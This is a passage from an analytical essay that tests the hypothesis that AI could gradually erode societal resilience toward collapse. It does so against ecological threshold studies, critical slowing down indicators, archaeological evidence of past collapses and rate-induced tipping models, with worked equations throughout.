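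He suspects that generative AI could also erode trust, because people who can get a plausible answer from a chatbot may see less need for experts. He admits that researchers still dispute how large the effect is, and even whether AI raises or lowers trust.

His equations also show how separate kinds of harm can make one another worse. In the simplest version, all damage adds up and every part of the system carries the same increased load. If one capacity has 15 percent damage, the load rises by 18 percent. If four capacities do, the damage totals 60 percent and the load rises to 2.5 times its original level. This is a precise mechanism for what Bales calls INTERACTION, but it depends on the four capacities sharing a load, and nobody has shown that they do in the case of science.

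Unlike most bridges, a society also has opponents who look for its weakest point. Sobkowicz considers this the most important difference from the physical and ecological cases, and cites campaigns that manufacture doubt about vaccines or the climate. Such campaigns may do more harm than their size suggests, because they concentrate on places where trust is already low.

The analogy fits less well when damage can heal. Sobkowicz estimates that institutions can quickly reverse some of the damage, such as the gaming of evaluation criteria, but can never recover lost institutional memory. A law without healing fits only the irreversible damage, so he turns to ecology and the fold for the reversible damage. He has not yet written equations for how his four proposed measures of scientific health change over time, and he treats both analogies as sources of hypotheses. He leaves open whether science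 is robust under strain or approaching a tipping point.

### How often thresholds turn up in nature

The idea of alternative stable states comes largely from ecology, so it matters how common thresholds are in ecosystems. Boettiger and colleagues describe laboratory yeast that grows poorly when its cells are too sparse, which creates the kind of fold in the first equation. They also describe a lake that researchers deliberately pushed towards a sudden transition by adding predatory fish, with a neighbouring lake for comparison. But successful demonstrations like these are weak evidence about the typical ecosystem.

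*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) draws on 36 sets of results from published meta-analyses, with 4,601 measured effects in total. Each effect is a comparison of a disturbed place with an undisturbed one, such as plant growth on fertilised and unfertilised plots. The pressures included warming, fishing, fertiliser and changes in land use, and many were stronger than anything ecosystems face today.

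The team ran three tests on each set. The results were as follows:

- In 23 of the 36 sets, the response changed as pressure increased.
- The spread of responses changed significantly in 8 sets. A sudden widening would suggest that some ecosystems had crossed a threshold and others had not, but only 3 of the 8 fitted that pattern. They concerned mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes after fertilisation.
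- None of the 36 sets showed two separate clusters of responses, which would have been the clearest sign of alternative stable states.

Responses mostly grew gradually with pressure and varied widely. Some were very large even under weak pressure, so an ecosystem without a visible threshold was not necessarily safe.

These tests could easily have missed real thresholds. If ten lakes each collapsed suddenly, the first at pollution level 1, the next at level 2, and so on up to 10, their average health would fall in a straight line. Hillebrand and colleagues checked for this problem with simulated data and found that moderate noise hid most thresholds from the tests for spread and clusters, unless every system had its threshold in the same place. They concluded that thresholds are too hard to detect to be a sound basis for environmental policy, but did not claim that none exist.

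Other ecologists replied that pooled data cannot overturn the direct evidence from particular ecosystems. They added that the possibility of a threshold can make people more careful, as it did in experiments with fishers in Colombia. Hillebrand and colleagues accepted that the individual cases are real but suspected publication bias, since papers that find only that no sudden change occurred are harder to publish. They also doubted that thresholds encourage caution in practice, because officials tend to set fishing quotas close to the highest permitted level.

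Another response is that the experiments were too short to capture slow changes, since they seldom lasted more than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. Long-term ecological records do cover such changes. *Special feature*, which introduces a collection of studies of these records, reports several cases in which ecosystems reorganised after their environment changed. But these cases may not all involve a threshold, because a very large outside change can reorganise an ecosystem without one.

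Hillebrand and colleagues appear to make the stronger case about what to assume by default, but their critics are right that a particular place can have a threshold that doesn't show up in an average. Neither side's evidence applies directly to human societies, because the 36 sets deliberately left out effects on public health and the economy.

### A more exact fourth premise

Kasirzadeh's fourth premise is that beyond some threshold, a modest shock has disproportionate effects. In the model with two stable states, a modest shock has such effects just before the threshold, and beyond it the society collapses without any shock. It would be more accurate to say that the smallest shock that can cause a collapse shrinks towards zero as conditions approach a threshold. When damage accumulates, the premise concerns how much damage has built up, since a weakened structure can fail under a load it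 used to carry.

Either version makes the premise easier to test, because researchers could look in a particular subsystem for reinforcing feedback strong enough to overwhelm balancing feedback, or for damage that speeds up further damage faster than people can repair it. Bank runs are a convincing case, since every withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw. It is much less obvious that a slow decline in the quality of news or the competence of a civil service would feed on itself so strongly. The premise is plausible for some parts of society, but nobody has shown that it holds for society as a whole.

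## Critical slowing down and whether collapse gives warning

Institutional performance gives little warning of a threshold, but the model with two stable states also predicts that institutions will recover more slowly from even small shocks as the threshold approaches. This is called critical slowing down. If societies show it, officials could get a warning without knowing where the threshold lies.

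### Why recovery slows near a threshold

The model was dx/dt = r + x − x³, where x is the health of institutions and r is outside conditions. Suppose a minor scandal moves health a small distance y away from its stable level. To find how fast y shrinks, put the stable level plus y into the equation and drop the terms in y² and y³, which are negligible when y is small. This leaves

dy/dt = −(3x² − 1)y

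where x is the stable level. The quantity 3x² − 1 is the return rate. It is 2 when health is 1, and it reaches zero at x = 0.58, exactly where the healthy state meets the tipping edge and disappears. If one unit of time is a year, the figures are as follows.

| Outside conditions (r) | Return rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Correlation between yearly readings | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
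| 0 | 2.00 | 4 months | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 | 1.32 | 6 months | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| −0.35 | 0.53 | 16 months | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Researchers can seldom cause a scandal to measure how fast an institution recovers, but small random shocks hit real institutions constantly, and slow recovery from them shows up in the record. More of one bad year's effect lasts into the next, so successive readings of the institution's health become more alike, with a correlation of e^(−rate), where rate is the recovery rate. The leftover effects also accumulate, so health varies more widely. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is proportional to 1/rate and nearly quadruples between the first row of the table and the last.

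Real systems have many variables. Their return rate is the size of the dominant eigenvalue, which describes how fast the most persistent disturbance fades (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*).

The society that declines in proportion to its causes, dx/dt = r − x, recovers at a rate of 1 however bad conditions get, and the correlation between one year's reading and the next stays at 0.37. An observer could therefore use critical slowing down to tell the two societies apart when a falling index could not.

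The clearest warning signs come late. At r = −0.2, conditions are halfway to the threshold, but variance has risen by only half. At r = −0.35, the signal is strong, but a typical fluctuation is two thirds of the distance to the tipping edge, and chance alone would probably cause collapse within a decade or two.

### How researchers look for the signal

Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought these ideas together in a 2009 paper in *Nature*, and Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, turned them into a practical guide. Suppose a tax office has 200 monthly readings of the share of people who pay on time. The usual procedure has four steps:

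1. Remove the trend. Subtract a smoothed version of the series, in which each value is a weighted average of its neighbours. Otherwise a long decline would make successive readings look alike even if recovery were fast.
2. Choose a moving window, often half the length of the series. The first window covers months 1 to 100, the next covers months 2 to 101, and so on.
3. Compute two indicators in every window. One is the variance. The other is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the average product of successive deviations from the mean, divided by the variance.
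4. Test whether the indicators rise, usually with a statistic called Kendall's τ. Compare every pair of windows, and subtract the share of pairs in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. If the later value is higher in 80 percent of pairs and lower in 20 percent, τ is 0.6.

A τ of 0.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 readings. One odd month therefore affects the indicators for a long time and can produce a steady trend by chance. A fair test compares the result with many simulated series in which resilience stays constant. Boettiger and colleagues report that the detrending method and the window length both affect whether the test detects anything, and that no indicator has consistently beaten the others.

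### Successes in the laboratory and in a lake

The method has worked in experiments. When researchers thinned laboratory yeast almost to the density at which the population collapses, variance and autocorrelation both rose. Cyanobacteria, microbes that grow less in too much light, recovered more slowly from disturbances as they approached their threshold. The most realistic success came in the lake where researchers added predatory fish. Its food web became more variable before the shift.

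These results show that critical slowing down can be measured outside computer simulations. But in each case the researchers had good reason to expect a fold before they began, and they pushed the system towards it themselves. Boettiger and colleagues think it is too early to apply the same methods to an unfamiliar system, in which a fold is only one of many possible mechanisms.

### How the signal can mislead

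A system can collapse without slowing down first. The fast benefits office described earlier clears half of its backlog every week and stops functioning if the backlog exceeds 2,000 claims. Suppose its staff become so tired that 1,100 claims would now make them quit, but they still clear half the backlog each week. An analyst would find no slowing before a surge of 1,200 claims shuts the office down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe ecological models in which the safe range shrinks like this and recovery even speeds up. Boettiger and colleagues discuss a predator-prey model in which the prey population becomes less variable as it approaches extinction.

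Chance shocks can also cause a shift without any earlier slowing. One team examined 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age and found no slowing before them in the ice-core record. The team concluded that random fluctuations had caused the changes, though another team disagrees.

Even when slowing occurs, it may not appear in the variable that researchers are watching. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of juvenile animals, adults and predators in which only the number of juveniles showed a warning sign, and only if random disturbances affected just the juveniles. Suweis and D'Odorico (2014), in *Early warning signs in social-ecological networks*, simulated networks of interacting parts and used the largest variance or covariance anywhere in the network as the warning sign. It detected nearly every approaching instability when all the links were mutually beneficial, but far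 fewer when the links were random or some parts gained at others' expense. A society contains both cooperation and conflict, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

The opposite error is slowing without a sudden shift. The ecologist Sonia Kéfi and colleagues found rising variance and autocorrelation in a model of grazing that has no threshold. A small change to the first equation shows how this can happen:

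dx/dt = r − 0.1x − x³

All the feedback here is balancing, so there is only one stable state. As r falls from 1.1 to 0, health declines smoothly from 1 to 0, while the return rate falls from 3.1 to 0.1 and the correlation between yearly readings rises from 0.05 to 0.90. If conditions improve, so does health. Similarly, Hagstrom and Levin point out that a magnet responds more slowly as it nears the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, although the magnetism fades continuously and the change is reversible. In such cases, slower recovery is still a loss of engineering resilience and may be harmful, but it doesn't mean that a collapse is coming.

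Changes in the shocks themselves can look like slowing. If shocks become twice as strong while institutions recover at the same speed, variance quadruples, which is slightly more than it rises in the table. Autocorrelation stays the same in that case, which is a good reason to compute both indicators. But if the shocks also become more persistent, so that half of each year's shock carries over into the next, the correlation between yearly readings at r = 0 rises from 0.14 to about 0.6, as high as it was close to the threshold. AI could have this effect by making political scandals larger or longer-lasting, even if it did not weaken the institutions that deal with them.

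In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) try to avoid this confusion by estimating the pull towards equilibrium and the randomness separately. In their simulations, comparing the two helps identify transitions caused by noise, but the estimates become very uncertain near the transition, when they are most needed.

Finally, the record may be too short. Boettiger and colleagues report that the indicators often fail at noise levels common in field data. The problem is worse for institutions than for lakes, since many social surveys take place only once a year.

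### The bias from studying collapses

Much of the early evidence came from systems that researchers already knew had tipped. Hagstrom and Levin blame this selection for many false alarms and call the error the *prosecutor's fallacy*. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that because a guilty person would probably match the evidence, someone who matches is probably guilty.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 institutions are approaching a threshold. An alarm goes off for 16 of those 20 (80 percent) and for 196 of the other 980 (20 percent). Someone who examined only the institutions that later collapsed would find that the alarm went off for 80 percent of them. But only 16 of the 212 alarms, about 8 percent, would be correct.

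A system can collapse by chance, with no change in its underlying conditions, and still appear to show critical slowing down beforehand. This is because a system that drifts over the tipping edge has usually just spent some time close to it, where the pull back towards health is weak. Boettiger and colleagues recommend fitting two models to the data, one with deteriorating conditions and one with stable conditions, and comparing how well they explain the record. They report that this method is more powerful than looking for trends in the indicators and gives fewer false positives when collapses happen by chance.

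### Honey bees, epilepsy and financial markets

The fairest tests compare systems that collapsed with similar ones that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

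The team scored each indicator by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive shows a stronger signal than a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect indicator scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, which scored 0.57 and 0.66.

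But with only five hives in each group, a score would have to reach about 0.92 to differ significantly from chance. The experiment therefore can't prove that the indicators are useless or that average temperature is better. The team's simulations are more informative. Simulated colonies do slow down before they collapse, but a year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, no matter how frequent the readings were. A significant signal took about 1,600 days to appear, much longer than an infested colony is likely to live.

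Hive temperature was also a poor measure of a colony's strength, since it sometimes stayed steady while the number of bees fell. Its natural fluctuations were already persistent, which can hide critical slowing down. An index of public trust could easily have both problems.

Epilepsy provides a much larger test. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from about 1,650 electrode sites in the brains of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. To guard against coincidence, they repeated the analysis 19 times for each patient with the seizure times shuffled, and counted an effect only if it was stronger with the real times than with every shuffled set.

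About a seventh of the sites passed, but in most of those, activity shifted toward faster recovery before seizures. Only two or three patients showed convincing slowing, at 1 or 2 percent of their sites. Both indicators also rose and fell with the time of day, so a researcher looking only at the hours before a seizure could easily have mistaken a daily rhythm for a warning.

The study is good evidence against a general warning in the last few hours, but provides little evidence about slower changes over weeks or months. However, *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) cites a 2020 paper by Matias Maturana and colleagues that presents critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility.

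Economists have also looked for slowing before financial crises. Among critical discussions of such signals, Wilkat and colleagues cite a test on financial crises and a study of how a warning might be missed in two major currency pairs. Markets produce far more data than surveys do, so short records should be less of a problem, but traders act on what they learn. If a rise in variance convinced them that a crash was coming, they might sell at once and cause it, or reduce their borrowing and prevent it. Voters, depositors and governments might also respond to such an analysis, unlike brain tissue or bee colonies.

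### What a warning would mean for AI governance

Kasirzadeh wants a network of oversight bodies that each watch a sector and share their data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She hopes they could detect when accumulated disruptions "approach critical thresholds". She answers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects by arguing that acknowledging the complexity allows more targeted monitoring. That explains why monitoring would be valuable, but the tests on bees and brains give little reason to think general-purpose indicators would be reliable enough for it.

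Suppose variance and autocorrelation both rose in twenty years of tax records, by more than chance could explain. This would show that disturbances had become larger and were lasting longer. If officials could rule out a change in the shocks, it would also show that recovery had slowed, which would probably be worth acting on. But it would not show that a threshold exists, that AI is responsible, or when any collapse would happen. Suweis and D'Odorico make a similar point about their networks, in which a rising indicator shows a loss of resilience but not how close the instability is.

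How seriously to take an alarm depends heavily on other evidence. The alarm in the earlier example was right only 8 percent of the time because few of the institutions were in danger. If a regulator already had good evidence of strong reinforcing feedback in one institution, and put the chance that it was approaching a threshold at 50 percent, the same alarm would raise that chance to 80 percent. Kasirzadeh's oversight bodies would therefore do best to study the feedback in each sector before they look for slowing.

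The absence of a signal is much less informative. Suppose that, with short and noisy records, the test detects only 30 percent of real approaches to a threshold and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of cases where no threshold is near. If the regulator initially put the chance of an approaching threshold at 50 percent, seeing no signal would lower that estimate only to about 47 percent. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports that conventional signals often miss shifts caused by rapid changes in conditions, so their absence is even less reassuring if AI changes conditions quickly. A company therefore could not use steady indicators to prove that its products were not eroding resilience.

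Narrower uses are more promising. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills as they rely on more capable AI, and suggests looking for critical slowing down in measures of those skills. It also proposes "fire drills" in which people practise working without AI to maintain their skills. These drills could also test recovery directly. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic AI for a day every few months and record how long its doctors took to regain their usual accuracy. If that time kept growing, the hospital would know that its doctors were taking longer to adjust to working without AI, whether or not a threshold lay ahead.

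## Signs of weakening before past societies collapsed

Few modern states have collapsed while anyone was measuring how fast they recovered from small shocks. Archaeologists and historians can study many past collapses, and several teams have searched the record for a loss of resilience beforehand. If such losses were common, they would provide some support from real societies for Kasirzadeh's second premise, that harms outpace repair.

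### Early farmers in Europe

Populations in Europe boomed after farming arrived and then often crashed. According to the science magazine Cosmos, some fell by 60 percent in less than a century. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) looked for critical slowing down before the crashes, using data from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago.

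No census of these people exists, so the team estimated population indirectly from radiocarbon dates. Radioactive carbon in a seed or bone decays at a known rate after the organism dies, so a laboratory can estimate the find's age as a spread of probabilities over many years. Adding up the spreads for a whole region gives a curve that should be higher when more people were leaving remains. In seven of nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse.

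The population of the Paris Basin crashed about 6,225 years ago. The news site IFLScience reports that warning signs appeared there about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, so the first came nearly six centuries before the crash.

The booms and crashes look real. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that the radiocarbon curves agree with the ages of skeletons in cemeteries, and *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes the same pattern in counts of settlements. The fine detail that the test relies on is less certain. Dating error spreads each find over decades, so neighbouring years on the curve look alike even if the real population fluctuated sharply. This effect is also stronger in some centuries than in others, which could produce a false trend. Downey and his colleagues simulated this problem and concluded that it was unlikely to explain their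 results. But all nine regions depend on the same kind of proxy, so they are not fully independent tests.

### Pueblo builders and their timber

Tree rings avoid most of the dating problem because they can show the exact year a tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly counts of felled trees from archaeological sites in the south-western United States. The record covers eight centuries and five transformations, in which construction slumped and people changed their settlements, pottery and rituals.

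The team's explanation is that people lost faith in the established way of life. Its model is

A(t) = tanh(P + c × A(t − 1) + noise)

where A is the average attitude, from −1 if everyone is content to 1 if everyone wants change. P is how serious people think their problems are, and c is the pressure to agree with others. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If c is 1.5, for example, about 7 percent of people want change when P is 0, and 18 percent when P is 0.2. At 0.21 the contented state no longer exists, and support for change climbs to 96 percent. The correlation between one year's attitude and the next rises from 0.39 at P = 0 to 0.87 at P = 0.2, so discontent after a bad harvest takes longer to fade.

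Attitudes leave no physical trace, but the team reasoned that unrest and insecurity would disrupt construction. It applied the usual procedure to each period's counts, mostly using 60-year windows. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations. The team compared the trends with 1,000 randomised series for each period and estimated a combined probability of 0.0038 that such a result would occur by chance. Variance also rose.

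Maize harvests do not explain the collapses well. Bad years occurred throughout the record, usually without a collapse, and some of the worst did no lasting damage. One would expect this if a society's internal condition determines which droughts it survives.

The team searched for slowing recovery while construction was growing, which could produce a false signal because larger counts are less noisy relative to their size. Suppose real building activity varies by 20 percent around its average, with a constant correlation of 0.5 from year to year, and chance determines which timbers survive for archaeologists to find. With an average of 20 trees a year, the measured correlation would be about 0.22. With 80 trees, it would be about 0.38, even though recovery had not slowed. Variance would rise too. The randomised series do not become less noisy over time, so the low P value does not rule out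 this error, though it does rule out some kinds of coincidence.

The fifth transformation was the most dramatic. In the late 1200s, the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. The indicators were erratic beforehand, and Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside factors, including a harsh climate. The data series for this period is too short to be confident, but if this explanation is right, even perfect monitoring of internal resilience would have missed the departure.

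Both studies also looked only at the approach to known collapses, so they are open to the prosecutor's fallacy. The Pueblo team also picked the dates of collapse by eye. Archaeologists can study societies that survived, too. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) describes a remote upland site in the north of Ireland that people continued to occupy through a thousand years of climate swings.

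### Whether states weaken with age

A third approach is to study how long states last rather than track small fluctuations. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. If the risk were the same at every age, a 200-year-old state would have the same prospects as a new one.

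The main analysis covered 324 premodern states. Andrew Curry's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, with 291 entries, showed a similar pattern. An earlier study of 42 empires found that risk stayed constant with age, but a sample that small could easily miss a change.

The accumulative hypothesis would predict a rise in risk as states age if they gradually lost the ability to absorb shocks. But missing data could produce some of the same pattern. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that historical databases may favour long-lived states. Suppose 1,000 states all face a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year. About 222 end within 50 years. If half of those left no trace, the recorded risk would be 12.5 percent for the first 50 years and 22 percent for the next 50, so states would seem to become more fragile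 with age. But to explain a rise over two centuries, records would also have to be missing for states that lasted well over a hundred years, which seems less likely.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. If some states are fragile from the start, they disappear first, and the average risk among the survivors falls. An individual state's risk of collapse might therefore rise faster with age than the average does, and the average might level off after two centuries only because the weakest states have already gone.

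A more serious problem is that very different events count as the "end" of a state. The 324 states come from the MOROS database, described in Luke Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), where an end can be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that replaced a Chinese dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp left out 30 cases with disputed dates or an unclear status as states, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, two of the most famous collapses. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the database, also offers a stricter version that counts only a loss of independence for more than 25 years. Neither version separates mass death from a change of rulers. The ageing study is therefore decent evidence that governments become easier to replace, but little evidence about whether the people they ruled faced a growing risk of catastrophe.

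### Populations that improved with practice

By contrast, the largest study of recovery found that frequent disturbances made past populations more resilient. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) analysed radiocarbon data from 16 regions over 30,000 years. It identified 154 downturns, periods when the radiocarbon curve fell clearly below expected growth. Half lasted longer than 98 years.

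For each downturn they measured *resistance*, which is higher when the fall is shallower, and *resilience*, which is higher when more of the loss has been made good by the end. Let b be the level at the start, x the lowest level and e the level at the end. If the end level is no higher than the start, their formulas come to

resistance = 1 − 2(b − x) / (b + (b − x))

resilience = 2(b − x) / ((b − x) + (b − e)) − 1

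A population index that fell from 100 to 60 and climbed back to 90 would score 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both. Frequency accounted for 46 percent of the variation in resistance and 29 percent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest this made them more vulnerable but gave them more chances to adapt. The team speculates that survivors learned about their land, built stronger networks for sharing knowledge and invested in infrastructure. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* reports that forests also regrew faster where disturbances had been more frequent.

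This directly challenges Kasirzadeh's second premise, because repeated harm may teach a society to recover faster as well as weaken it. In an earlier example, a society that repaired 5 percent of its damage each year suffered a 10-unit shock every five years, and the tenth shock pushed it past its limit of 40. Suppose instead that each shock teaches people to repair faster, raising the yearly rate by half a percentage point. Damage then peaks at about 29 units and starts to fall after the seventh shock.

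The finding is weaker than it appears because of how the team defined frequency. For each downturn, it divided the number of downturns the region had experienced so far by the length of the current one. A region's fourth downturn therefore scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 400. Short downturns have less time to become deep, so they would tend to score well on both frequency and resistance even if nobody had learned from earlier ones. A better test would be whether a region's fifth downturn was milder than its first, whatever their lengths. The sample also leaves out regions with no reported downturns, some of which may have been the most resilient, and a population that died out after its second downturn could not contribute a third.

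Even if the effect is real, it need not contradict the Neolithic and Pueblo results. A population could become hardier over thousands of years of droughts and still weaken in the decades before a particular crisis. Learning also depends on people surviving, recognising what went wrong and meeting something similar again. *The Cultural Project*, a study of Neolithic Alsace, mentions the idea that constant danger can foster "a culture of disaster", in which people routinely take precautions. Banks might learn in this way from AI-enabled fraud, since they can see their losses and the same tricks recur. People would learn much less from manipulation that they never notice, or that makes them distrust accurate reports of what went wrong.

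### The dispute over collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave the best-known general account of collapse, which he defined as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, roads and armies, all of which take resources to maintain. The best solutions tend to come first, so later ones bring smaller benefits. Suppose each new layer of administration consumes 10 units of grain a year, and the first adds 40 units to the harvest, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. The third layer adds only as much grain as it consumes, and the fourth leaves the society worse off. With less in reserve, the society may then collapse after a drought or invasion it would once have survived.

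In Tainter's theory, as in the accumulative hypothesis, a slow loss of reserves makes an ordinary shock fatal. But in his account, societies weaken through solving problems and need not suffer a series of harms. He also thought giving up costly complexity could be a reasonable choice for many people, such as peasants who no longer had to pay for an empire.

Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse* (2010), object to the word "collapse", arguing that people in supposedly collapsed societies usually moved, reorganised and carried on. The Maya abandoned many of their great cities, but millions of Maya live in Mexico and Central America today. The Pueblo farmers who left the Four Corners joined or founded communities to the south and south-east, and their descendants still live in the region. Many archaeologists now prefer the term "transformation", which *The human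 experience of social transformation* defines as a lasting, major change in settlement, economy or political organisation that substantially alters people's lives.

In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) compared two cases in the American Southwest. Settlement sizes became more variable before the violent upheaval at Mesa Verde, but also before a much more orderly change in the Zuni area. Greater variability may therefore signal a large change without showing whether it will be good or bad, a distinction that is crucial for existential risk. The hypothesis also raises the possibility of human extinction, whereas none of these societies went extinct, and the survivors kept the ability to reorganise.

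The critics can go too far, however, and "transformation" seems too mild a word for some declines. A population that loses more than half its members has suffered a disaster, whatever its descendants later achieve. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* finds a break in the region's population during a later Neolithic decline, and pollen shows forest growing back between 2900 and 2500 BC.

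Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He sees many early states as systems of domination made fragile by inequality and greedy elites, and argues that ordinary people often benefited when these states fell. But he expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because the world is so interconnected and has nuclear weapons.

### From farming villages to industrial societies

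Some of the proposed causes of ancient decline still exist. The ageing study lists environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich an elite. Industrial societies have also largely lost the option of moving away and farming elsewhere. Pueblo families could walk to another valley and plant maize, but most city dwellers today don't know how to grow enough food to live on, and there would not be enough land nearby if they did. Tainter thought that a modern state could hardly collapse alone, since its neighbours would absorb or support it, and that the next collapse would therefore be global.

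By the same argument, small shocks may now be easier to survive. A Neolithic village whose harvest failed had few outsiders to turn to, whereas a modern country can import grain, borrow money and receive aid. Modern states also have science, public health services and elections, which let them find some problems early and replace bad leaders without a revolution. Tim Lenton, a co-author of the ageing study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Industrial societies have far more ways to do this.

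The ancient evidence makes it plausible that a society can weaken from within while it appears to thrive, since the Pueblo signal appeared during building booms. It gives much less reason to expect such weakening to end in permanent ruin, and none of it shows what a new technology does to an industrial state. The timescales also differ. The Pueblo study needed windows of 60 yearly readings for most periods, so the same test starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would not have a complete first window until the early 2080s.

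## When change comes too fast for institutions to follow

In the model with two stable states, outside conditions change slowly, so a society stays near its stable level until that level disappears. AI might change conditions much faster. *Rate-induced tipping* is a shift that occurs because conditions change too fast for a system to follow, even though they never cross a critical level. If societies can tip this way, a change that would be harmless over fifty years could be ruinous if it happened in five.

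### A system that falls behind

*Tipping points in open systems* gives a simple example:

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

Here x is the state of the system, L is the level of outside conditions, and m is a positive constant. With m = 1, x has a stable level at −1 − L and a tipping edge 2 units above it, at 1 − L, for any constant L. No level of L is dangerous, because a stable state always exists. But if L rises at a steady rate v, the stable level and the edge both move down, and x has to fall with them to stay below the edge.

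To see whether it can, let y = x + L. Then dy/dt = y² − m + v, which has an equilibrium only if v is below m. At v = 0.5, y settles at −0.71, compared with −1 if L stood still, so the system lags 0.29 units behind its stable level but is safe. At v = 1.2 there is no equilibrium, and x escapes.

The reason lies in how the system's catch-up speed depends on its lag, G, which is the distance between x and its moving stable level. The catch-up speed is G(2 − G). It rises to a maximum of 1 when the lag is 1, then falls to zero at the edge, where the lag is 2. If the stable level keeps moving faster than that maximum, the system falls further and further behind.

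| Rate of change (v) | Time until the system crosses the edge | Total change in L by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | none is enough |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 1.2 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Even very fast change is harmless if it stops soon enough. A total rise in L of less than 2, however quick, cannot carry the edge past a system that started at its stable level. If L rises at a rate of 1.2 but stops before time 5.1, the system recovers fully.

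Steady change also makes a system more fragile while it lasts. With L constant, a shock of 2 units is needed to push x past the threshold. The required shock falls to 1.41 at v = 0.5 and to 0.63 at v = 0.9. Rapid change can therefore reduce ecological resilience without any build-up of damage, and the resilience returns when the change slows. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not distinguish this temporary loss from accumulated harm. The difference matters because a pause would restore resilience lost to rapid change but might do little about accumulated harm.

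The example also suggests that calculating a safe speed from how well institutions handle small problems could give too high a figure. At rest, this system recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2, and the edge is 2 units away. If recovery stayed that strong all the way to the edge, the system could keep up with change at a rate of 4. The real limit is 1, because the pull weakens as the lag grows.

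### Warning signs during a burst of change

Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, used the same equation but let L rise by 3 units along an S-shaped curve, fastest in the middle. L can then reach a peak speed of up to 3, three times the steady limit, without tipping the system, because it moves that fast only briefly. They set the speed slightly below the critical value and added random shocks, so that only the shocks could tip the system.

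Both standard indicators of critical slowing down responded late. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when L was changing fastest, and variance rose later still. But escape was also late, most likely about 1.5 time units after the fastest change, so both indicators rose before the system was most likely to tip. If a time unit were a year, officials would have about eighteen months, enough for one or two readings from an annual survey.

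Better indicators may be possible. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) looks for signals of both kinds of tipping, using artificial data and a simulation of Atlantic Ocean circulation.

### From power grids to social networks

Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* that rate-induced tipping is probably common because people are now changing the climate, infrastructure and economies so quickly. The only human system they model is an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment. In the model, a rise in demand causes a blackout when it happens quickly, even though the grid can handle a slower rise to the same peak.

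Ritchie and colleagues' real example is a near-blackout in England after a 1990 World Cup semi-final, which they mistakenly place in the European Championship. The grid's operators had prepared for a surge in demand at the end of the match, but they had not expected extra time and penalties. When the match ended, demand rose too quickly for them to react comfortably. Ritchie and colleagues call this "arguably" a case of rate-induced tipping. But the blackout did not happen, so the episode is better evidence that rapid change can strain a control system than that it can push one into a different state.

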